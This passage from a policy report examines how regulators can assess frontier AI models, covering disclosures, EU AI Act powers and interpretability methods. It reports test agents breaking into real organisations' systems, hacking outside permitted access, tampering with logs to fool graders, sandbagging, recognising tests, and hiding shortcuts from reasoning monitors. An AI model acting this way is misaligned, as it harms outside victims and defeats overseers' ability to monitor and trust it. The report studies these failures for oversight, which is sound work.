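By contrast, EU law required OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra, which contains no evidence from the model's internals. The two documents serve different purposes. A good training-content summary would help a photographer enforce a copyright more than any study of activations would, but Anthropic's analysis could give a safety official some evidence about whether good test results would carry over to real use.

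A weakness of voluntary evidence is that the company decides what to publish. If Anthropic ran ten such analyses and reported only the clearest one, readers could not tell.

Anthropic's most extensive voluntary disclosure is its Risk Report of August 2026, which runs to 186 pages. The company's policy provides for such a report every three to six months. In this one, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. Anthropic also acknowledged that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, which would weaken the behavioural evidence for their safety, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

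Some of the most revealing passages are about process. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with revealing things it did not have to, and lists several of its admissions. Agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring. Anthropic had trained a model on misaligned behaviour during a production run. It had also exposed models' chains of thought to grading during training, which can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good to the grader. These facts help readers decide how far to trust the rest of the evidence. For example, harmless-looking reasoning in a safety test is less reassuring if training has rewarded the model for how its reasoning looks.

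### What outside reviewers found

Outsiders have checked a few of these documents. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its developers' work. METR published one review of the February version and another of a revised text that Anthropic sent it in March, and expected the public version to change accordingly. METR (2026) also reviewed the section of Anthropic's February Risk Report on the danger of AI automating AI research, and found that the original text did not adequately support the section's conclusion. It again expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

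METR was more critical of the August report. "Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report" (METR, October 2026) assessed the claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

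METR and Anthropic therefore agreed on the rating, but METR's reason is less reassuring because an argument from limited capabilities stops applying when a more capable model arrives. Good evidence that a model is not misaligned might stay valid for longer, but neither behavioural tests nor the available work on internals had provided enough of it.

During the review, METR also saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR's earlier pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), stated that redacted information was not important to its conclusions except where noted. Readers could not have told from the public documents alone whether the redacted information was important.

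SB 53 also lets outsiders compare a company's conduct with its published promises. In early 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity, and the Midas Project argued that this rating triggered protections against the model acting deceptively or undermining its developer's controls. OpenAI replied that the framework required those protections only if a model could also work autonomously over long periods, which it said this one had not been shown to do. It said it was confident it had complied.

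The Midas Project could make this complaint only because OpenAI had published both its framework and its rating of the model. The dispute was about how to interpret one of OpenAI's own rules. A ruling would have settled whether OpenAI had to apply the extra safeguards, but not whether the model was inclined to deceive anyone.

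## What incidents and official inquiries have brought to light

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models they were testing for hacking ability had broken into other organisations' computer systems. Developers choose what to put in a framework or system card, but neither company expected these events. Their accounts show how far a developer can explain its model's behaviour after an incident, and the European Commission's response shows what a regulator asks for.

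The cases are detailed but few, and the public knows only about those that someone noticed and disclosed. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company searched its records because OpenAI had just announced a break-in. It found three incidents, the earliest from April, and neither of the two victims it reached had noticed anything. Other developers may have missed similar incidents, so these cases cannot show how common the behaviour is.

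### The attack on Hugging Face

On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on its incident. The models were working as agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, in a test environment that OpenAI had tried to isolate from the internet. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that its products use to block dangerous hacking. A research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the activity, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

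| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed unauthorised internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert went off, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service, and shut it down |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resumed |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again |
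| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led OpenAI to connect its own models to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed the incident |
| 25 July | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the prototype |

OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals. Staff had linked the message board to a hacking test by late June, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not see its significance when they handled the July outage. A regulator could use these facts to judge OpenAI's alerts and chain of command without knowing how the models work.

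OpenAI concludes that the agents were trying to cheat, having inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their exercises and gone looking for them. The 898 exercises included 198 that no model had solved in OpenAI's tests, and these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved exercise was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the message board when OpenAI let them work for longer.

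The company traces this habit to training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to copy the original, and the training process rewarded the copying. Cheating became more common over the training runs behind the incident, and in one of those runs agents increasingly probed the computer systems around them.

The evidence for these explanations comes from OpenAI's training records and from its reviews of chains of thought, actions and outputs in millions of runs. The agents' actions and written reasoning agree, which is good evidence that they were looking for answers, but the evidence is weaker on why shortcuts in training led to an attack on another company. For example, OpenAI believes the agents began messaging each other without authorisation because it had trained them to collaborate through an official tool. The records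 show that serious cases of unauthorised messaging rose during training, but not that the tool caused them. Researchers could test this by training a model without the tool, or by checking whether the same internal patterns are active in authorised and unauthorised messaging.

After the incident, OpenAI repeated the exercises with the instructions and surrounding software from its products, and found that these could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This gives the company a practical way to reduce the danger. But the experiment does not show how the instructions suppress the behaviour, so nobody can be sure they would work as well in a different setting.

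OpenAI has also expanded its automated monitoring of chains of thought. It estimates that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. That estimate depends on the models writing openly in their chains of thought about what they are doing. In this case they did, even when they tampered with their outputs or message logs to hide their cheating from OpenAI's automated graders.

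These attempts might count as deception under SB 53, since the graders belonged to OpenAI and the exercises were not designed to elicit deception. But OpenAI found little evidence that the models had tried to fool human reviewers. To count, the episode would also have to demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

### Anthropic's three incidents

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Each run was an exercise in which the model was meant to break into a fictional target and retrieve a piece of secret information. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

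The three models responded differently to signs that a target was real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four of its runs but continued its attack. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. An internal research model broke into another company but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The third model, Claude Mythos 5, wrote that publishing its malicious software would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then argued that the internet it could see must be a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. It published the software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.

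Anthropic regards the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that it blames the test setup more than the models' goals. In a later post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence. It thinks its newer models may respond better to signs that a target is real, but cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

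Anthropic bases its account of the models' reasons on transcripts, including their written reasoning, and cites no analysis of activations. This leaves the Mythos 5 case ambiguous. The model may have continued because it had concluded that the internet was fake, or it may have been going to attack anyway and used the simulation argument as a rationalisation. Clearer instructions about which systems were real might prevent the first failure but not the second. The second possibility is worth taking seriously because, in the Opus 4.7 runs, the model continued after recognising that the target was real.

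To investigate this, Anthropic could repeat the exercise in a properly sealed environment, tell the model that the targets are real, and see whether it still attacks. It could also suppress the internal patterns that accompany recognition of a test, as it did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the attacks stopped, that would suggest the model's assessment of its surroundings had influenced its actions.

When Anthropic published its account, it was discussing an independent review with METR that would include all the transcripts and "sampling access" to the models. With that access, METR could query the models and collect their answers, which would be enough to run the first of these experiments but not the second.

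### What the companies had to disclose

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the incidents before they told the public, according to officials quoted in TVN24's *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia. UE reaguje na incydenty z AI*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, later confirmed that both companies had filed incident reports, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said the AI Act requires this reporting.

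*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers incidents that happen during testing. The Act has exemptions for research and development before a model goes on the market, according to *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026), an article on the French technology site KultureGeek. Those exemptions would be a better defence for OpenAI's prototype than for a model already on sale. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the Act does not cover testing, a developer could keep some of its most dangerous incidents from the AI Office, because companies test for dangerous abilities before they release a model.

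The public accounts were voluntary, because incident reports under the EU code and SB 53 go to the authorities. OpenAI published far more than these rules require, including mistakes by its own staff, and said METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research would publish independent findings about the models' behaviour.

Much of the underlying evidence is still confidential. OpenAI's report refers to one affected company only as "Organization 1", and Anthropic did not name its three victims. To protect them, Anthropic withheld all but one of the transcripts and promised to release that one with light redactions. Outsiders therefore have to rely on Anthropic's interpretation of reasoning they mostly cannot read.

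### The Commission's power to request information

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Its simplest tool is a request for information under *Article 91*, which helps it assess whether a provider complies. It can ask for the documents the Act requires and any other information it needs for that assessment. It must give the legal basis, the purpose and a deadline.

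If a developer had analysed its model's activations after an incident, the Commission could ask for any results it needed to assess compliance.

### The Commission's power to examine a model

Article 92 is the Act's most direct legal route for a regulator to examine a model. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board, in either of these situations:

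- It wants to assess whether a provider complies with the Act, and "the information gathered pursuant to Article 91 is insufficient".
- It wants "to investigate systemic risks at Union level" from a model with systemic risk, "in particular following a qualified alert from the scientific panel", a group of independent experts.

The AI Office therefore has to request information under Article 91 before an evaluation only when it is checking compliance. It can investigate a systemic risk without that step, and the words "in particular" suggest that it does not have to wait for the panel's alert. An attack like the one on Hugging Face could justify an evaluation even if the company had answered every question.

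For either purpose, the Commission can request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API lets other software query a model. Source code shows how a developer trains and runs a model, but not what the weights encode.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to request a model's weights, use of the infrastructure that hosts the model, and "access to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". The provider may have to give the Commission every level of access that its own employees have. The regulation has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

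Article 92 of the regulation, which covers access, does not mention activations, but a model's state while it answers a question would naturally include them. On that reading, the Commission's experts could run experiments on a model's internals to find out why it refuses dangerous requests. The Commission decides on access under Article 92, whereas the code of practice gives evaluators access to activations only "as appropriate", and the company initially decides what that means.

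The Commission's request must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the fines for refusing. Access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", so a provider could argue that ordinary queries would be enough. But the provider may not impose technical constraints that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logs that would track what the evaluators do, which would make it harder for the provider to train its next model to pass the same tests.

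Article 92 does not require the provider to explain its model. The AI Office or its experts would have to figure out how it works, and they might fail, as the provider's own researchers often do. Choosing experts could also be difficult. The Commission must consider whether an expert has had a contract with any provider in the previous 12 months, which could count against some of the people who know these models best.

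The Commission can act on an evaluation that doesn't explain why a model behaves as it does. According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can request measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk. It can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Evidence that a model repeatedly attacks outside systems could raise such a concern even if nobody knew why it did so.

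### The first requests, in August 2026

The Commission first used its power to request information in late August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, gives the date as 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The later date cannot be right for the first requests, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) quoted a Commission spokesman about them on 26 August. Virkkunen posted about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), which may explain the mistake.

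One set of requests concerned safety and security. Virkkunen told reporters that the largest companies were asked what measures they had in place, how they had used external experts to test their models, and how they monitored models after release. In the other set, the more than 30 companies without training-content summaries were asked for the summaries and for details of how they complied with copyright law.

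The Commission did not initially name the recipients. In October, Virkkunen said they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

These requests were mostly for process disclosure. The answers about external testing might include some behavioural evidence, but none of the known questions are about how a model produces its outputs.

### Later questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

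According to Virkkunen, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents on 6 November, though Bloomberg's sources say it did so in October. The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe and which models were involved. Virkkunen said the companies' reports had not given the Commission an overall picture and that it had learned of some cases from the press. The companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

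According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The question about monitoring comes closest to asking how the models work. If a model can plan an attack without writing the plan down, the safeguard OpenAI adopted after the Hugging Face incident could miss it. But a company could answer the Commission's question by testing how often its monitors catch bad behaviour, without examining the model's activations.

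Documents are the right source for most of these questions. Network logs and transcripts can show how many organisations a model attacked and whether any were in Europe, which activations cannot. Documents are less useful for predicting whether Opus 4.7 would again continue after recognising that a target was real. Such a prediction would require at least new behavioural tests, and perhaps an analysis of the model's internals.

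The Commission does not appear to have used Article 92 on either company's models. A spokesperson said in early December that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The statement does not cover other developers. Bloomberg's sources expect the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. It could evaluate their models before or after opening proceedings. A company's admission that it did not know what its agents had done would be a strong sign that the information obtained under Article 91 was insufficient.

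### Can the AI Office run its own tests?

The AI Office may not have enough staff to use its legal powers fully. Before those powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

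The office has started to bring in outside help. It appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, and the European Commission reports that its call for tenders on technical assistance includes a contract to evaluate the safety and security of AI agents. Pour Demain and other groups have urged EU leaders to go beyond requesting information and build the capacity to verify developers' claims, including their evaluation results.

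The AI Office would also face the problem that both companies had if it tested agents. To find out how well a model can hack, the Office's evaluators would have to let it try, possibly with its safeguards off. The regulation allows them to use the developer's infrastructure, but OpenAI's agents took control of parts of OpenAI's. If the evaluators built their own test environment instead, they would have to contain a model that might be better than they are at finding security flaws.

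## What experiments on model internals have shown

The Commission can now request a model's weights and, on the natural reading of its regulation, its activations too. How much the Commission's experts could learn from them depends on current interpretability methods. If a law required such work, regulators could get answers to some narrow questions, such as whether a model can distinguish a test from real use, but not a full account of how a large model produces its outputs, because nobody has one.

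### How the main methods work

Suppose the experts want to know why a chatbot refuses questions about chemical weapons. They could begin with a probe, a small classifier that detects one property from the model's activations. They would give the model 1,000 dangerous questions and 1,000 harmless chemistry questions and record the activations at one layer, perhaps 8,000 numbers for each question. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights until the dangerous questions score high and the harmless ones score low. The experts then test the probe on new questions.

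If the probe still works, the activations contain information about danger, but the model might not use that information when it refuses. The probe may also have learned to detect something else that separates the two sets of questions, such as the names of toxic chemicals. It would then react to a harmless question about how hospitals treat nerve agent poisoning.

With a probe, the experts have to decide in advance what to look for. Decomposition methods try to break the activations into meaningful parts without a target. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a large dictionary of patterns, called features:

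*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Here *h* is the list of activations, each *d* is a pattern from the dictionary, and each *f* is the strength of that pattern for the current input. Training penalises both errors in the sum and large strengths, so only a few features have a nonzero strength for any one input. Researchers then read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and give it a label, such as "nerve agents". The label is a guess, and the analysis misses anything the sum fails to reproduce.

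Causal tracing works backwards from an output. If a model begins its refusal with "Sorry", researchers estimate how much each neuron or feature in the layers below raised the probability of that word. They keep the largest contributors and repeat the process for each one until they reach the words of the question. The result is a diagram of the main routes through the network, called a circuit. Orgad and colleagues point out that many such studies explain only a single predicted word, whereas people use models to write whole answers. They also argue that a typical finding, such as that two layers interact, is too vague to help a developer fix a fault.

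Probes, features and circuits all produce hypotheses, which the experts can test by intervening on the model. For example, they could subtract the average activations for harmless questions from the average for dangerous ones. The difference is a pattern, *v*, that they can add to the activations, *h*, while the model answers a new question, changing them to *h* + *αv*. The number *α* sets the strength of the adjustment, and a negative value suppresses the pattern. If adding the pattern starts refusals or suppressing it stops them, the pattern influences refusals. However, a large adjustment can put the network into a state that it never reaches in normal use, so the result may reveal little about how it normally behaves.

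### Contests to find a hidden objective

Researchers test audits by planting something in a model and seeing whether auditors who don't know what it is can find it. Researchers can't score an audit of an ordinary model, because nobody knows everything the model has learned.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran an influential contest to uncover a model's hidden objective. They gave the model the objective of reward hacking, which means earning rewards in a way the developers did not intend, and trained it to conceal this. Four teams with different access to the model looked for the objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

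The contest shows that auditors can uncover an objective that a model conceals, which was far from obvious beforehand. It is much weaker evidence about the value of white-box access, because there were only four teams and they also differed in skill. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there would still be a one-in-four chance that it was the team with the least access. All four teams also studied the same model, so the result might not hold for a different objective or a different way of planting it. The researchers could not rerun the contest with the same people, who by then knew the answer.

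Auditors had a harder time in a later contest, described in Taylor, Black and colleagues' *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One team trained some models to underperform on purpose, and another tried to identify them. The auditors misjudged most of the models in the first phase. Reading transcripts and trying different prompts did not expose the sandbagging models. Probes for deception correctly flagged one of them but also wrongly flagged models with other unusual behaviours, and the auditors found it hard to know when to trust a probe.

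The most effective way to detect sandbagging in the contest was to train the suspect model further on the same kind of task. This requires more access than a customer has, but it does not require interpreting activations, and the EU code already suggests it. The contest therefore gives little evidence that the state of the art in detecting sandbagging requires analysing internals, though better probes could change that.

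### An audit of 56 models

AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI agent, which can repeat an investigation as often as the researchers like. Sheshadri and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic or in its fellows programme, planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. One copy secretly favours Russia's geopolitical interests, for example, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The team planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on documents that describe it. It then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

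The investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most experiments it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the researchers counted the audit as a success if any guess was right.

| Extra tool | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with another model writing the prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
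| Making the model write the user's messages, with the same help | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with the same help | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the help | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Adding a pattern associated with honesty to the activations | White-box | 22.3% |

The best tools did not need access to the model's internals, but they relied on methods that many chatbots do not allow, such as writing the start of the model's answer or making the model produce the user's side of the conversation. A regulator with only a customer's account might therefore miss much of what these tools can find.

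How much the white-box tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model. On models trained on documents, with the weaker training against confession, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on conversations, they made almost no difference. With the stronger training against confession, they reduced the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words, did better.

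Some individual results were more encouraging. One model was hostile to AI regulation but only showed this when discussing specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 audits by chatting, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which pointed it towards features related to regulation and criticism of government, and in 14 with an activation oracle. But two black-box tools reached 15, so even here a tester could have found the hostility without access to the model's internals.

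The averages partly reflect the investigator agent's limits. When a model had learned to cheat on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder identified features related to the input and output formats of programming problems. The agent saw this evidence but still asked general questions about puzzles and code. A human expert, or one of the much stronger models released since, might have done better. Honesty steering often made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time following up these false confessions.

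These experiments may also overstate how well white-box tools work on real models. Training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small part of the network, and researchers can often read those changes. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a behaviour that emerged gradually in ordinary training might be more widely spread and harder to find.

A further experiment helps explain why black-box audits do so well. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an agent with black-box and white-box tools looked for biases that researchers had planted in a set of models. When a bias affected an answer, some models mentioned it in their chains of thought and others rarely did. Black-box audits succeeded more often on models that mentioned their bias more often (a correlation of 0.79, where 1 is perfect). Much of the success of black-box methods may therefore depend on models writing down what they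 are doing. If future models do this less, the comparison with white-box methods could change.

### Can the model tell that it is in a test?

Companies have also used these methods on models they were about to release, where nobody knew the right answer in advance. In September 2025, for example, Anthropic published an analysis of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised when it was being tested.

Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes a test that used a series of emails designed to trick the model into blackmailing someone. When researchers suppressed the features that seemed to represent something artificial about the emails, the model mentioned much less often that it might be in a test, and in some cases it misbehaved more. Anthropic concluded that the model had become better at recognising tests during training, and that this recognition affected some of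 its behaviour even when the model did not mention it.

With the features suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. The experiment therefore suggested that the test results were somewhat too favorable, but it did not reveal a dangerous model. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* covers both short scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave and longer simulated conversations, so the analysis did not rely only on the blackmail emails. An official could use the size of such an effect to decide how large a safety margin to demand.

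Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers used a tool that describes activations in words and compared its descriptions with the model's own text. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online digest of the card, gives the results for individual turns in simulated conversations.

| What the researchers found in a turn | Share of turns |
|---|---|
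| No sign that the model recognised a test | 83.0% |
| Unclear signs in the activations | 9.4% |
| Signs in the activations only | 6.5% |
| Signs in the text only | 0.8% |
| Signs in both | 0.3% |

Someone who read only the text would have found signs that the model recognized a test in 1.1% of turns and missed another 6.5%. This is good evidence that activations can reveal things a transcript doesn't. But in 0.8% of turns, the text referred to a test and the tool found no clear sign of recognition in the activations. Those were almost three quarters of the turns with such text, and a regulator that relied on activations alone would have missed them. The unclear cases outnumber all the clear ones, so the true rate of recognition could be 8% or twice that.

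The problem persists in later models. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 also recognises tests at a significant rate and does not always mention it. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Mowshowitz concludes from Google's safety report that the Gemini model also recognises tests much more often.

Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 internally represents reckless or destructive actions as violations when it takes them to achieve a user's goals. This makes it a little less likely that the model made an innocent mistake when it published malicious software on the real internet after arguing that the internet was a simulation. But the finding is about behaviour in Anthropic's tests, and only an analysis of that run could show whether the model believed its own argument.

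### Whether single neurons are readable

Many of the weaknesses of these methods come from the difficulty of dividing a network into parts that people can understand. By 2023 most researchers had given up on using individual neurons, the most obvious parts. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons were not a natural unit for human understanding, since many responded to a mixture of unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the theory that a network with too few neurons stores several unrelated concepts in each one. Researchers used sparse autoencoders to try to separate these concepts.

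Nick Cammarata, who helped establish this view, rejected it in October 2026. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each direction as a separate "neuron pole". In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he estimates that about 90% of the neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. He does not yet understand 2–4% of them.

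Cammarata thinks that in most neurons that seem to mix unrelated ideas, the ideas are related and accumulated as the neuron developed. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined two unrelated things.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in Anthropic's fellows programme, reached a similar conclusion a month later by a different method. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in a small Llama model activates for both the author of the fourth Gospel and a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. The two subjects are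 unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John".

The example also shows how much these percentages depend on definitions. A researcher who asks what activates this neuron will find two unrelated jobs, but one who asks what it contributes will find only one. Cammarata calls his 90% figure a rough pointer and acknowledges that it depends on where he draws the line, including how many of a neuron's weaker activations he counts. In 2023, when he worked at OpenAI, his project could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model. That is a large improvement, but the standard changed along with the tools, and Mowshowitz cautions in *I Can See Everything* that going from 1.7% to 90% is not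 a like-for-like comparison.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* quotes him as calling the essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Even if the 90% figure is right, someone could understand what each of those neurons means without understanding how the network reached an answer.

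To find out how many neurons an answer involves, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues kept only the most active neurons in each layer for each token, switched off the rest, and measured how much worse the model's predictions became (*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, 2026). *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that keeping 320 of 4,096 neurons per layer increased the prediction error by 2.9%. Researchers can therefore ignore 92% of the neurons with only a small increase in error, but in a model with 40 such layers they would still have 12,800 neurons to consider for one token.

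Inneratom-ai repeated the test on 23 open models and found that larger models are simpler in that they need a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but harder to analyse because they need more neurons in total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number of neurons needed was about 20 times as high in the largest. The frontier models that SB 53 covers are larger still, and most studies of neurons have used smaller, open models.

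If neurons are readable, regulators would benefit because anyone with a model's weights already has its neurons. Sparse autoencoders are expensive to train, have to be built separately for each model, and leave part of the activations unexplained. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits built from neurons need no more parts than circuits built from an autoencoder's features, so researchers may be able to trace the causes of a model's behavior without first training a second network.

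So far, though, simpler methods often do as well or better at specific jobs. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) found that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Orgad and colleagues cite a benchmark in which prompting and further training often controlled a model's behaviour better than interpretability methods did. A company that wants a better filter may therefore have little reason to study its model's neurons, although a regulator has more reason to do so if it wants to know why the filter is needed.

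### Why reading the model's reasoning is not enough

A regulator could instead read the model's chain of thought, which takes little effort and no special training. The reasoning is often informative, as OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack showed. But developers can unintentionally make it less reliable during training, and this may not be visible in the text.

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The model could avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer writing about them.

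According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while signs of cheating in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

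An overseer who counted suspicious words would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half, although it had probably increased. If the 26% rise applies to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty was not based on the reasoning. The model in that run mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty itself probably caused the change. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any product, and the researchers identified shortcuts imperfectly, by typical features of the solutions. The effect could be much larger or smaller in a large model. Even if the result is not typical, it is a problem for regulators, who would usually not know whether a developer had made the same mistake.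 This is why Anthropic's admission that it had exposed some models' reasoning to grading is important.

Google says it avoids training models against the systems that monitor their reasoning, and it has urged other companies to do the same. Even without such training, some models can control what they write in their reasoning. Mowshowitz reads the safety report as showing that Gemini 4 Argon can often get past a monitor of its reasoning when it has a motive to, although this makes it worse at hard tasks. Cheng points out that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is better at controlling its reasoning than current models, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark that measures this ability did not exist yet.

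Activations are harder for a model to disguise in this way, because it needs them to produce the answer. But a developer that trained a model to satisfy a probe might teach it to represent the same information in a form the probe doesn't detect.

### Proving that a dangerous mechanism is absent

Analysis of model internals has been most convincing when it has found something. Some developers use "unlearning" methods to try to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model. Shone and Dunlap examined models that had supposedly unlearned material useful for cyberattacks, and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Behavioural tests might have suggested that the knowledge was gone. An official relying on a similar claim about chemical weapons would want to know if the knowledge was only hidden, since someone might find a way to recover it.

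The official would also like assurance that a model contains no mechanism for deceiving its developer or for helping with a weapon when someone uses a secret phrase. No current method can provide this. Finding the mechanism behind one refusal, or showing that one suspicious pattern is harmless, reveals very little about the rest of the network.

Random sampling works well for test questions but is much less useful for finding dangerous mechanisms inside a model. Suppose experts examined 1,000 randomly chosen neurons in a model with five million and found none that were dangerous. They could be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a thousand neurons were dangerous, but that would still allow for up to 15,000 in the whole model. A harmful mechanism might need only a few.

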